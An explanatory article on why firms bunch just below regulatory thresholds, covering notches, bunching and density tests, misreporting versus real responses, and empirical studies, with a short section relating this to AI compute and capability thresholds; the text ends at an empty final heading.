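# Why firms stay just below regulatory thresholds, and what this means for AI thresholds

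## What is a regulatory threshold, and what does it mean to bunch below one?

A regulatory threshold is a fixed value of some measured quantity above which extra legal duties apply to a firm or product. The quantity may be the number of employees, annual sales, tonnes of a pollutant or the amount of computation used to develop an AI model. At many thresholds, more firms sit just below the threshold than one would expect if firms ignored it. Economists call this bunching. Some of these firms have kept the quantity down to stay below the threshold, while others may only have reported a lower figure. This difference matters when judging whether the rule works.

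### Why regulators draw fixed lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, treats a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds the value comes under closer scrutiny. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are generally exempt from the record-keeping duties of federal labour law, which spares small firms a burden. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, which focuses officials on the few institutions whose failure would do the most damage.

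Some regulatory lines are outright limits rather than thresholds that add duties. For example, American firms may not sell a children's product whose accessible parts contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. A firm close to a limit has much the same incentive to stay below it as a firm close to a threshold.

The reasoning is clearest for value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect on their sales at each stage of the supply chain. Most governments set a registration threshold, a level of annual turnover below which a business need not charge the tax. The United Nations paper *The VAT treatment of small enterprises* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that ten percent of registered businesses bring in ninety percent of the revenue. Collecting from the rest costs the tax office a lot and brings in little. It also hurts small businesses, because the cost of complying takes a larger share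 of their turnover and many of them keep no proper accounts. Economists therefore look for the turnover at which the tax gained by registering one more business equals the combined cost of paperwork and administration. If registering one more corner shop would cost $800 a year and bring in $500 in tax, the threshold is too low.

The other reason is that a threshold is easy to apply. An official can check turnover against a number without judging the business. The United Nations paper recommends a single threshold for everyone because separate thresholds for each sector would require officials to decide which sector each business belongs to.

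Thresholds are convenient, but most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A firm with 50 employees resembles a firm with 49 in nearly every respect except its legal duties. A threshold also has to rest on something regulators can measure, even where that is a poor measure of the risk.

Thresholds like these are common. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026), a study of a Finnish payroll tax, notes that every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, except the United States has a VAT, and that almost all of the countries with a VAT set a registration threshold. It also cites an OECD count of more than 2,500 policies for small and medium-sized enterprises, which typically depend on a firm's employment, turnover or assets.

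That second figure appears to come from the database that the OECD describes in *Scalers as drivers of competitiveness*, which covers support measures in five fields. About 45 percent of the measures are financial help, so the figure is a rough sign of how often governments sort firms by size, not a count of legal duties. Losing help can still discourage growth, as a new duty does. For example, in certain French rural zones, firms with fewer than 51 employees paid no social security contributions on a new hire for a year (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*).

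Governments also change thresholds. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, Poland raised its VAT threshold from 200,000 to 240,000 zloty in 2026, and Hungary raised its own from 18 million to 20 million forints, with a further rise due by 2027.

### What bunching looks like

In a bar chart of French manufacturing firms by number of employees, the bars generally shorten from left to right, because small firms outnumber large ones. Just before 50 employees the bars bulge upwards, and at 50 they drop sharply. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 firms with 49 employees and 160 with 50. A French firm that reaches 50 must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, so 49 is the largest size at which a firm avoids these duties. The same economists found no such bulge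 in the United States.

Bunching is an unusual pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold, and the excess mass is the number of cases beyond what a smooth distribution would put there. Both describe cases as a group. Any single firm with 49 employees may have 49 for reasons unrelated to the law, and the chart cannot show which firms would otherwise have grown.

It also can't show how the firms got there. The French chart uses the numbers that employers declare, and the peak disappears when researchers count workers from administrative records, according to *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* by IPP, a French policy research institute.

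### Four ways to end up below a line

A firm that wants to be under a threshold can change what it actually does, misreport, split or relabel its activity, or choose the test or assessor that gives the lower result. The law treats these responses very differently.

A real response means that the firm actually stays smaller, emits less or redesigns its product, which is lawful. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in the later version of their French study, describe staying small as a legal way to avoid the regulation, and a manager who does so can still raise output through longer hours or more machinery. Whether the regulator should welcome a real response depends on the rule. An emissions limit is meant to make factories cut their emissions, but a rule that applies from fifty workers is not meant to stop firms from hiring the fiftieth.

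Misreporting means declaring a value that differs from the true one, and it is generally unlawful. For VAT, it usually means under-reporting sales. The United Nations paper cites British evidence that businesses tend to do this when they buy few inputs, face strong competition and sell mainly to consumers. Consumers cannot reclaim the tax, so a hairdresser who does not charge it can undercut one who does, and a trader with few purchases has little tax to reclaim by registering. Auditors can look for businesses whose turnover stays persistently just under the threshold, and for those whose reported turnover rises when the threshold rises. Even where misreporting is illegal, it may carry little risk. Askenazy and colleagues found that French employers who understated their headcount in tax filings faced virtually no penalty.

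A firm can stay below a threshold without misreporting its size by splitting up. The owner of a firm that is about to reach 50 employees can run two firms of 25 instead. The drawbacks are that the two firms must file separate accounts and show that they operate autonomously, and the owner loses some control. The United Nations paper reports that a trader nearing the VAT threshold may open a second business, often close to the first. Some countries allow this, while others have rules that count the businesses together when their finances or management are linked.

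In Britain, whether a split counts as artificial depends on the facts of the case. In *Cancellation in particular cases*, the tax authority, HMRC, instructs staff to report any split they suspect is artificial, and to keep the business registered for VAT until they are satisfied that it has genuinely become two. Owners sometimes win these disputes. Tax Adviser, a British professional magazine, describes the 2017 case of Mr and Mrs Belcher, who ran two hair salons, each below the VAT threshold. Although the couple had filed a partnership tax return, the tribunal accepted that they had no conscious intention to run a single business.

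Relabelling means changing the category a firm is placed in instead of its size. Several countries, including Ireland and France, set different VAT thresholds for goods and services, and where the tax office is weak, a business can often escape registration by claiming to belong to another sector. Choosing between two labels that both fit is lawful, but giving a false description is a form of misreporting.

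When a threshold depends on a test or assessment, a firm can choose the test or the assessor to get a result below it. Suppose three competent laboratories test the same product against a threshold of 100 and report 96, 104 and 109, and the maker files only the 96 report. Nobody has forged anything, and each laboratory may have worked properly. Whether the maker has broken the law depends on whether regulators fixed the test method, picked the laboratory or required the maker to submit every result. If they did none of these things, the choice may well be lawful. It is also hard to detect, because the maker may never disclose the unfavourable reports.

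### Numbers, judgements and who keeps the record

How much room a firm has for these manoeuvres depends partly on what the threshold measures. Two honest accountants with the same books should arrive at nearly the same turnover, but two honest tribunals could disagree about whether two salons are really one business. An investigator might find a fact that contradicts a false number. When the threshold depends on a judgement, there is often no such fact, only another expert who would have decided differently, so the choice of assessor matters most in these cases.

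The distinction is blurry because a firm's size depends on how its workers are counted. In the years that Askenazy and colleagues studied, French employers' tax returns had to give the average of their headcounts on the last day of each quarter, while the duty to set up a works council depended on full-time equivalents over several months. A firm with many part-time workers could truthfully have 55 employees on its tax return and 45 under the works council rule.

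It also matters who does the measuring. A self-assessed measure is determined by the regulated firm or someone it hires. An independent record is a measure of the same quantity kept by someone with no stake in the result. Comparing the two can separate a real response from misreporting. If firms bunch in their own declarations but not in the independent record, the declarations are suspect. If they bunch in both, they probably did change their behaviour. Tax offices make this comparison when they check VAT returns against other data they hold.

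Some records are more independent of the firm than others. French social security records also start with the employer, but each entry concerns a named worker whose pension depends on it, and inspectors look for undeclared staff. A rule can also fail when no outside record exists. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule covered them. As a result, very few visibly complied.

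### Two kinds of AI threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. The best-known one is in the European Union's AI Act, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined it for the European Commission's research centre. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Compute is a proxy for capability, and regulators may also consider other criteria, such as test results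 or the number of business users, so a model below the threshold may still face these duties.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's safety framework or in law, that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, it might be the point at which a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues describe industry frameworks that set explicit thresholds and apply them using measured capabilities. A developer whose model stays below the threshold can make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This argument depends heavily on the tests, because a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Outsiders with enough access can rerun the tests, but when the developer designs them, runs them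 and interprets the scores, the result is a self-assessment that involves the developer's judgement.

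## Why does a fixed line make firms stop short of it, and how is the effect measured?

At many regulatory thresholds, including the French one at 50 employees, a firm takes on the whole cost of the rule as soon as it reaches the line. Economists call this jump in cost a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of this research, contrasts notches with kinks, where the total cost doesn't jump at the line but each step beyond it costs more than the steps before. For example, an income tax of 20 percent on each euro up to a limit and 30 percent on each euro above it has a kink at the limit.

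Notches also occur outside the regulation of firms. *Buenas Notches*, an article on notches in tax policy, mentions Medicaid, the American public health insurance that people lose once their earnings pass a set level. A quantity discount can be a notch that encourages buyers to cross the threshold, because ordering one more unit lowers the total bill.

### A worked example

Suppose that reaching 50 employees costs a firm 20,000 euros a year in extra duties. A firm's best size, n, is the headcount at which it would earn the most without the rule. A firm whose best size is above 49 can still stop at 49, but it then turns away business and loses 500 × (n − 49)² euros a year. The loss grows with the square of the gap between n and 49 because the last worker a firm hires brings in barely more than their wage, while each earlier worker brings in more.

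A firm whose best size is 50 employees loses 500 euros by staying at 49 but saves 20,000 euros by avoiding the duties. At a best size of 55, the loss is 18,000 euros, so the firm still gains by staying at 49. At 56, the loss is 24,500 euros, so the firm grows and accepts the duties. If there are 100 firms at each best size, 700 end up with 49 employees and none with 50 to 55. The 600 firms that held back employ 2,100 fewer people in total than they otherwise would.

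Suppose a firm can also misreport. It employs as many people as it likes and declares 49, at a cost of 1,000 euros a year for each employee it leaves out. That sum covers the work of keeping false records and the fine the firm expects to pay on average. Each firm picks one way to avoid the rule, or obeys it if that is cheaper.

| Best size | Loss from staying at 49 (euros) | Cost of hiding workers (euros) | Choice if hiding is impossible | Choice if hiding is possible |
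|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 1,000 | shrink | shrink |
| 51 | 2,000 | 2,000 | shrink | either |
| 52 | 4,500 | 3,000 | shrink | misreport |
| 55 | 18,000 | 6,000 | shrink | misreport |
| 56 | 24,500 | 7,000 | obey | misreport |
| 68 | 180,500 | 19,000 | obey | misreport |
| 69 | 200,000 | 20,000 | obey | obey (no gain from hiding) |

The firms with best sizes of 52 to 68 all misreport, so the official chart shows 2,000 firms at 49. The spike is almost three times as tall as before, but true sizes barely change. At most 300 firms really have 49 employees, and the number of missing jobs falls from 2,100 to between 100 and 300, depending on what the firms with a best size of 51 do.

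Shrinking soon becomes expensive, whereas hiding a twentieth worker costs no more than hiding the first. A threshold therefore distorts reports over a wider range of firm sizes when the measured quantity is cheap to misreport. The difference grows with the cost of the rule. If the duties cost 40,000 euros, shrinking alone would affect firms with best sizes up to 57 workers, and misreporting would affect firms up to 88. An inspector is more likely to notice twenty missing people than one, so the cost per hidden worker probably rises, which would make the range narrower. But the assumed 1,000 euros per hidden worker may be too high for France, where Askenazy and colleagues found virtually no penalty for understating headcount in tax filings.

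### Measuring the pile-up

Real firms are not spread evenly, with 100 at each size, so a researcher has to estimate how many would have been at 49 without the rule. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) makes this kind of estimate for income tax in Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees in tax.

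They grouped taxpayers into bars 100 rupees wide and set aside the bars around each notch, where the tax had clearly affected what people reported. They then fitted to the remaining bars a polynomial, a flexible curve of the form a + bz + cz² and so on up to the ninth power, where z is income. The height of this curve across the gap estimates how many taxpayers would have been there without the notch. The excess mass is the actual count on the favourable side of the notch minus the count under the curve.

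In the worked example without misreporting, the researcher would set aside the bars from 49 to 55 and fit a curve to the rest, which is flat at 100. There are 700 firms at 49 where the curve predicts 100, so the excess mass is 600. From 50 to 55 the curve predicts 600 firms and there are none. These two numbers match because every firm missing above the line has turned up just below it. Dividing the excess by the height of the curve gives 6, which is how many employees the furthest-moving firm gave up. In general:

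excess mass ≈ height of the smooth curve at the line × distance moved by the furthest-moving firm

In Pakistan, among self-employed people who did not report round thousands, the excess was 16 to 44 times the height of the curve.

The result depends on which bars the researcher sets aside. If the gap in the example ended at 52, the empty bars from 53 to 55 would pull the curve down and make the excess look too large. Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide by World Bank economists, explains that researchers chose the gap by eye in early studies and now usually repeat the estimate with different gaps and polynomials. The method also assumes that firms move only a short distance and in one direction, and that the distribution would have been smooth without the rule.

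Sometimes the spike is blurred because firms cannot control their size exactly. A bank that wants to stay under $10 billion in assets may end up anywhere a little below it. For such cases, *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (Alvero, 2022) proposes measuring the bulge in the cumulative distribution, which is the running total of banks up to each size. Noise spreads the spike thinly across neighbouring bars of a histogram, but the extra banks still appear in the running total.

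### Testing for a jump at the line

A simpler test checks only whether the number of firms changes abruptly at the line. McCrary (2007) devised the standard version, the density test, in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. He imagines a doctor planning to give a heart drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in waiting room B. If the patients find out, room A will be crowded. The test looks for the same kind of crowding on one side of a threshold.

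To run the test, the researcher first draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which crosses the line. The researcher then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the line, to estimate the height at the line from each side. The test statistic is the logarithm of the height just above the line minus the logarithm of the height just below it. It is zero if there is no jump and about −0.69 if the height halves at the line. If the difference is large relative to its margin of error, chance is unlikely to explain it.

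Using the test, McCrary found no jump at 50 percent in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the vote share precisely. He found strong evidence of a jump in votes by House members, who can count and trade votes beforehand. He also suggests that, because American equal employment law covers firms with 15 or more employees, an owner who wants to discriminate might stop at 14.

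The test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers mark an exam that decides who must attend summer school. They fail some pupils who had just passed but would benefit from the school, and pass an equal number who had just failed but would not benefit, so the count on each side stays the same. This matters less for most regulatory thresholds, which push firms in only one direction.

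Headcount poses a different problem because it is always a whole number. According to *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016), the usual tests can perform poorly on such measures.

Finding no significant jump at the line also doesn't show that there is no manipulation, since tests on small samples can often miss a good deal of it. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications. In over 44 percent of them, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50 percent at the line.

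### Checking that the rule caused the spike

The most convincing check is to look at the same line when the rule does not apply. Alvero compares the sizes of American banks before and after the Dodd–Frank Act, around the thresholds set by the Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Pakistan allowed the reverse check in 2008, when the government let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, which in effect removed the old notches. Kleven and Waseem found that the pile-ups at those points and the gaps above them vanished. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

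Another check uses placebo lines, values where no rule applies. *The Costs of Firm Growth*, by Miglino and Roma, measures bunching among Italian firms in 2022 at every multiple of 5,000 euros of revenue from 10,000 to 9 million. The 65,000 euro line, at which sole proprietors lost a favourable flat tax, showed more bunching than 99.9 percent of the other lines. The 4 million euro line, above which a company must appoint a board of statutory auditors, exceeded only about 70 percent of them. Some placebo lines are so close to a real one that they pick up part of its spike, which makes the test slightly too strict. Even so, nearly a third of the other lines matched the spike at 4 million euros, so it could easily be noise.

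People like to report round numbers, and this can be mistaken for bunching at a threshold. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed in Pakistan reported their income in whole thousands, with a spike at 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate did not change. The notches, where the rate did change, were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore estimated how much people favour similar round numbers that are not notches, and subtracted that amount. They also allowed for monthly rounding, since 240,000 a year is a round 20,000 a month. The direction of the error depends on which side of the line the round number falls. In Pakistan an income of exactly 300,000 was still taxed at the lower rate, so rounding exaggerated the bunching. Under a rule that starts at 50 employees, firms that round to 50 are counted above the line, which partly hides the bunching.

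Researchers can also look for bunching where firms or people do not know the line. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, studied a Danish bank, Jensen's employer, that reviews transactions above secret thresholds. Money launderers who learned a threshold would split large payments to stay under it. The researchers added the excess just below each threshold to the shortfall just above it, and found no sign of splitting. The distribution of payments also stayed the same when the bank changed its threshold. To test how small an effect they could detect, the researchers planted split payments in simulated data. Their method reliably detected splitting when it involved 0.5 percent of transactions. At 0.1 percent, it missed the splitting in a sample of 50,000 transactions but usually detected it in a sample of 250,000.

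### Real change or misreporting

None of these checks shows whether the firms below the line are really smaller. In the worked example, a spike of 2,000 firms passes all of them, although most of those firms are lying about their size. The spike appears when the rule begins, is missing at placebo lines, and has nothing to do with rounding.

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching in American tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. The self-employed report their own income, whereas employers report what wage earners receive. A simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern, as Saez notes, though the self-employed may also find it easier to change how much they work.

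Researchers can answer this more directly with a second record of the same quantity. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported. Bunching in the employers' figures is probably real, because few people can evade tax on income that someone else reports. On this basis, about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

### The curve that nobody can observe

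The estimate of excess mass depends on the smooth curve assumed beneath it, and no data show how many firms there would have been at each size without the rule. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that this undermines much of what economists infer from bunching. The size of a spike depends on two unknowns, how far firms move and how many would otherwise have been at each size. An excess of 600 firms could mean that firms moved down from six sizes with 100 firms each, three sizes with 200, or twelve sizes with 50.

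In the worked example, the empty bars from 50 to 55 give a clear answer. Real charts rarely have so clean a gap; for example, 160 French firms had exactly 50 employees. A kink leaves no gap, because people further up also reduce their income and fill the space. Economists use a number called the elasticity to measure how strongly people respond to a tax. For kinks, Blomquist and colleagues proved that any positive elasticity fits the observed incomes exactly if one assumes a suitable distribution of people. In their illustration, three elasticities, the largest four times the smallest, produce the same chart. At a notch, the number of people who bunch is equally uninformative. The gap above the notch can reveal the elasticity, but only if the researcher has assumed the right formula for people's preferences.

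Blomquist and colleagues still accept that bunching at a kink shows that people respond to the tax, since a smoothly distributed population that ignored it would produce no spike. They also show that the data become informative again if the researcher assumes plausible upper and lower limits for the hidden curve, although the resulting range was wide with data like Saez's. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, proposes testing such assumptions against cases where the threshold has moved or against a comparison group.

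More data will not solve the problem. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, calculated how large the error in an estimated elasticity can be when the researcher assumes only that the hidden curve is fairly smooth. For a small kink, the worst-case error is roughly proportional to

√((γ + d) / (n d²)) + d^s

Here d is the size of the kink, n is the number of observations, γ is the share of cases that sit at the line for unrelated reasons, and s, a number between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the curve is. The first term is sampling error, which disappears as n grows. The second comes from the hidden curve and does not depend on n. A smaller kink reduces the second term because people cross a shorter stretch of the hidden curve, but it increases the first because fewer people bunch.

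For firm size, the critique matters more for small effects than for large ones. An excess of a few percent could appear or disappear with a different polynomial, but no reasonable curve would explain away a bar several times as tall as its neighbours.

### From the spike to the cost of the rule

The height of a spike depends on how easily firms can adjust as well as on how much the rule costs. In the worked example, a researcher who sees that firms came from sizes up to 55 and knows the loss formula can estimate the rule's cost. It must be more than 18,000 euros, or the firms from size 55 would not have stopped below the line, and less than 24,500 euros, or those from size 56 would have stopped too. If shrinking cost twice as much, the same spike would imply a rule costing between 36,000 and 49,000 euros. If the researcher mistook the spike of 2,000 misreporting firms for real shrinking,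 the estimate would be at least 180,500 euros, nine times the true cost.

Inattention biases the estimate the other way. If half of the firms with best sizes of 50 to 55 never reacted, the excess would be 300 instead of 600, and the rule would seem to cost firms much less than it does. Kleven and Waseem could correct for this because, under the Pakistani tax, someone earning 305,000 rupees took home less than someone earning 300,000, so nobody who understood the tax and could easily adjust would choose to earn 305,000. Yet 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in such ranges did not move, nor did about 90 percent of wage earners. Dividing the excess by the share who did respond implies that, if everyone had reacted, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. Even after this correction, the elasticities were modest, at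 about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed. The spikes were large because the notches gave people a strong reason to move.

Miglino and Roma get around the problem by starting with Italy's requirement for statutory auditors, because they can observe its cost in the fees that companies pay. The bunching at that threshold shows how readily firms adjust, and they use that to estimate the cost of other rules. For example, they estimate that the extra protection against dismissal that begins at 15 employees costs firms near the line about 1 percent of their value added. The starting measurement is weak, because the excess at the auditors' revenue threshold was only 1.3 percent and barely stood out from those at the placebo lines.

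Alvero used bunching to estimate what the Dodd–Frank Act cost American banks and got figures well below the banks' own. Banks that oppose a regulation have a reason to overstate its cost, but bunching would understate it if some banks could not easily limit their size. The true cost may therefore lie between the two estimates.

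## Do firms hold their size down to avoid a rule?

Many firms stay just below a threshold to avoid a rule, but the share that does so varies greatly between thresholds. Researchers have looked for bunching in the value of companies' traded shares, in sales, in assets and in the prices of public contracts. They found spikes several times the expected height at some thresholds and no bunching at others, even with data on millions of firms.

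### American companies and the value of their shares

A company's public float is the market value of its shares, excluding those held by managers, directors and the largest owners. Each listed American company states on the first page of its annual report what its float was on the last business day of its second financial quarter. Several disclosure rules apply only to companies whose float is above a fixed amount.

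Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected these figures for 1994 to 2018 and looked at three thresholds. Until 2008, companies with less than $25 million of float and less than $25 million of revenue could file shorter reports. From 2002, companies with less than $75 million of float had more time to file. They also didn't have to hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls, a requirement many consider the costliest part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which was passed after a run of accounting scandals. From 2012, newly listed companies with less than $700 million of float were exempt from that audit too, along with several reporting duties.

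At all three thresholds, the number of companies dropped abruptly just above the line in the years when the rule applied. There was no such drop in other years or at three placebo lines. When a rule applied, companies just below the line had more debt than those just above it and paid out more to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, when the float is measured, but not in the third. The two groups did not differ in investment or insider shareholdings. The companies just below the line seem to have reduced the value of their traded shares without shrinking the business.

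Replacing shares with debt has a cost, because it moves a company away from its best mix of funding. Ewens and colleagues took a formula for this cost from earlier research. In simplified form, it is:

annual loss = ½ × c × z × (1 − T/z)²

Here T is the threshold, z is the float the company would otherwise have, and c combines interest rates, the cost of debt and the company's valuation. At the $75 million line, the researchers estimate that the largest company to hold its float down would otherwise have had one of $95 million. Staying below the line costs it $122,000 a year, so the rule must cost it about the same. At the $25 million line the annual cost is $26,000, and at the $700 million line it is $710,000.

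The study's best-known result is that these rules cost the median company 4.1 percent of its market value. The researchers scaled the costs to companies of other sizes using survey and audit data, in which a company with 1 percent more float pays about 0.4 percent more. Scaling the cost down from the $700 million line to the median company's float of $102 million gives $293,000 a year. At a 7 percent discount rate, that has a present value of about $4.2 million, or 4.1 percent of the float. The estimate therefore depends on the scaling and on newly listed companies about eight times the median size. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), puts the cost at 4.3 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 percent under different scaling assumptions. For companies near the thresholds, where the evidence is more direct, each rule costs 1.2 to 1.8 percent.

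### A smaller effect in the same filings

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, used the same kind of filings from 1993 to 2015 and found only modest bunching just below the $75 million line, and none before the threshold existed. From 2003 to 2015, companies reported a float between $66 million and $75 million 1,272 times, where a smooth curve predicted 1,121. The excess of 151 is about 12 companies a year. All but 5 of the 151 came in 2003 to 2009, and the data for 2010 to 2015 rule out an excess of more than 44.

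The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ewens and colleagues measured bunching at the $75 million line only in 2003 to 2007, and Dharmapala also finds bunching in those years. They also kept only companies that had been below the line the year before. This matters because a company that has crossed the line generally keeps its extra duties until its float falls below $50 million, so it gains nothing by slipping back to $74 million. Dharmapala removed 1,508 observations of companies that had slipped back in this way, but still counted those already above the line.

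The largest disagreement is about how far companies moved. Ewens and colleagues estimate that companies gave up as much as $20 million of float, while Dharmapala estimates at most $1.6 million, even in the early years. Dharmapala's figure assumes that every company near the line responds. If only 8 percent did, the same excess of companies below the line could include some that gave up $20 million. Ewens and colleagues allow for companies that don't respond. Because share price movements blur the spike below the line, they also measure the bulge in the running total of companies, as Alvero proposed. These differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

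Dharmapala also declines to estimate the rule's cost from the spike, because the filings don't show how hard it is for companies to control their float. Ewens and colleagues do so by assuming that companies adjust their float only through debt, at the cost given by their formula. But Dharmapala cites a study by Gao, which found that companies facing high audit costs classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders. That is probably much cheaper than borrowing. If many companies did this, the rule costs less than Ewens and colleagues estimate, because a smaller cost would have been enough to make them avoid it.

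It is less clear why the bunching faded. Companies and their auditors may have learned to do the checks more cheaply, or the companies most averse to the rule may have outgrown the threshold. Dharmapala also suggests that companies initially stayed below it partly because they feared further rules. From 2008, companies below $75 million could also file shorter reports. The bunching faded despite this added reason to stay below, which suggests that the audit became less of a burden. But after 2012, many newly listed companies could avoid the audit without staying below $75 million.

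Even in the early years, few companies stayed below the threshold for long. Ewens told Columbia Business School that managing the float takes time and energy, and that a company that wants to grow will eventually cross the threshold.

### Costs that companies report and costs that they reveal

In surveys, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for the Sarbanes–Oxley rule, about four times what Ewens and colleagues infer at the $75 million line. Part of the difference is because the surveyed companies were mostly larger. The inferred cost is closer to the $150,000 that the same companies reported paying their auditors for the check. The inferred costs were 10 to 70 percent below those from surveys and previous studies, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, which summarizes an earlier version of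 the research.

The costs that Alvero inferred for American banks under the Dodd–Frank Act were substantial, but they too were lower than the banks' own estimates. Firms may exaggerate their costs, and the two methods may also measure different things. A bank or company deciding whether to cross a threshold weighs the cost of the rule against any benefit, such as cheaper borrowing because lenders trust its accounts, while surveys usually cover only the cost.

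### Finnish firms near the line and far above it

Registering for VAT brings both a tax and paperwork, and either could make a business stay small. *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (2016) found that many Finnish firms kept their sales just below the level at which registration becomes compulsory. The VAT rate and the reporting requirements both varied, so the researchers could compare their effects. They concluded that the paperwork caused this bunching and the tax rate did not, and they found that the paperwork also slowed the growth of small firms. If they are right, simpler returns would reduce the bunching more than a lower tax rate would.

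A threshold can also reduce the number of firms far above it. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each year 4 percent of the small ones grow past a line and 12 percent of the large ones shrink back below it. The number of large firms settles at 250, because 30 firms then move in each direction. If a tax above the line makes one in four of the growing firms hold back, only about eight fewer firms cross in the first year, which is easy to overlook. But firms keep holding back every year, and the number of large firms eventually settles at 200, a fifth lower.

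Jysmä and colleagues tested this idea on a Finnish payroll tax, using records on all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016. From 1973 to 2009, firms paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual depreciation, the accounting charge for wear on equipment and buildings, exceeded 50,500 euros. While the tax was in force, about 18 percent fewer firms were above this threshold than would have been without it. The shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount of depreciation, far outside the narrow range that a bunching study examines. The researchers also used only data from before the tax was abolished to predict what firm sizes would be without it, and the sizes observed afterwards closely matched the prediction.

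The tax also lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent among the firms it affected. A standard comparison of firms above and below the line, before and after the tax was abolished, shows almost no effect. It treats the firms below the line as unaffected, but some of them were small only because of the tax. When the tax ended, they crossed the line, which changed the make-up of both groups.

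### Public contracts in Colombia

Public agencies also avoid thresholds. In Colombia, an agency can use a quick procedure for a purchase that the agency itself estimates to be worth less than a small-purchase threshold. The procedure has a five-day invitation, and the contract goes to the lowest price. Above a second threshold, ten times higher, many purchases need an open tender. Both thresholds depend on the agency's annual budget.

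Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, compared 512,237 purchases from 2015 to 2026 with the thresholds that applied to each agency in each year. Just below the small-purchase line, they found 49,631 more contracts than a smooth curve predicts. This excess made up 86 percent of all contracts within 5 percent below the line, so that range had about seven times as many contracts as expected. Below the tender line, the excess was 3,157 contracts, or 63 percent.

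The thresholds are set in multiples of the minimum wage, so they move every January, by between 3.5 and 23 percent, while round numbers stay where they are. The spike moved with the thresholds, and the researchers found no excess at the previous year's thresholds. Agencies bunched at the threshold for their own budget but not at those for other budgets. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure above and below the tender threshold, did not bunch there. Some other purchases to which the thresholds did not apply bunched a little, perhaps because officials use the threshold as a convenient figure when they budget. The researchers attribute roughly a tenth of the main effect to this habit.

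Chile provides a further check because its government abolished one of its tender thresholds in 2024. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found an excess of tenders below that threshold while it existed, and no excess in 2025 and 2026.

It is harder to tell what the agencies would have done without the threshold. If officials had only trimmed purchases that were slightly too large, the number of contracts missing above the threshold would match the excess below it. At the small-purchase threshold, the contracts missing from the range up to one and a half times that amount account for only 31 percent of the excess. The researchers checked whether agencies had split large purchases among several contracts and found that this explains little of the rest. Agencies may also have used the quick procedure for purchases they would otherwise have made another way, such as by contracting directly with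 a chosen supplier. The 49,631 is therefore not a count of contracts whose value officials reduced.

Keeping contracts below the tender line seems to be expensive. Contracts that agencies had kept just below it attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 for contracts just above it. The winning price was 4.6 percent below the estimate for the contracts kept below the line, compared with 8.7 percent for those just above. Ordinary contracts of the same value had almost as few bidders, so the simpler procedure probably explains most of the lost competition. The law also lets agencies enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46 percent of the contracts kept below the tender line ended up above it.

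### Thresholds with no bunching

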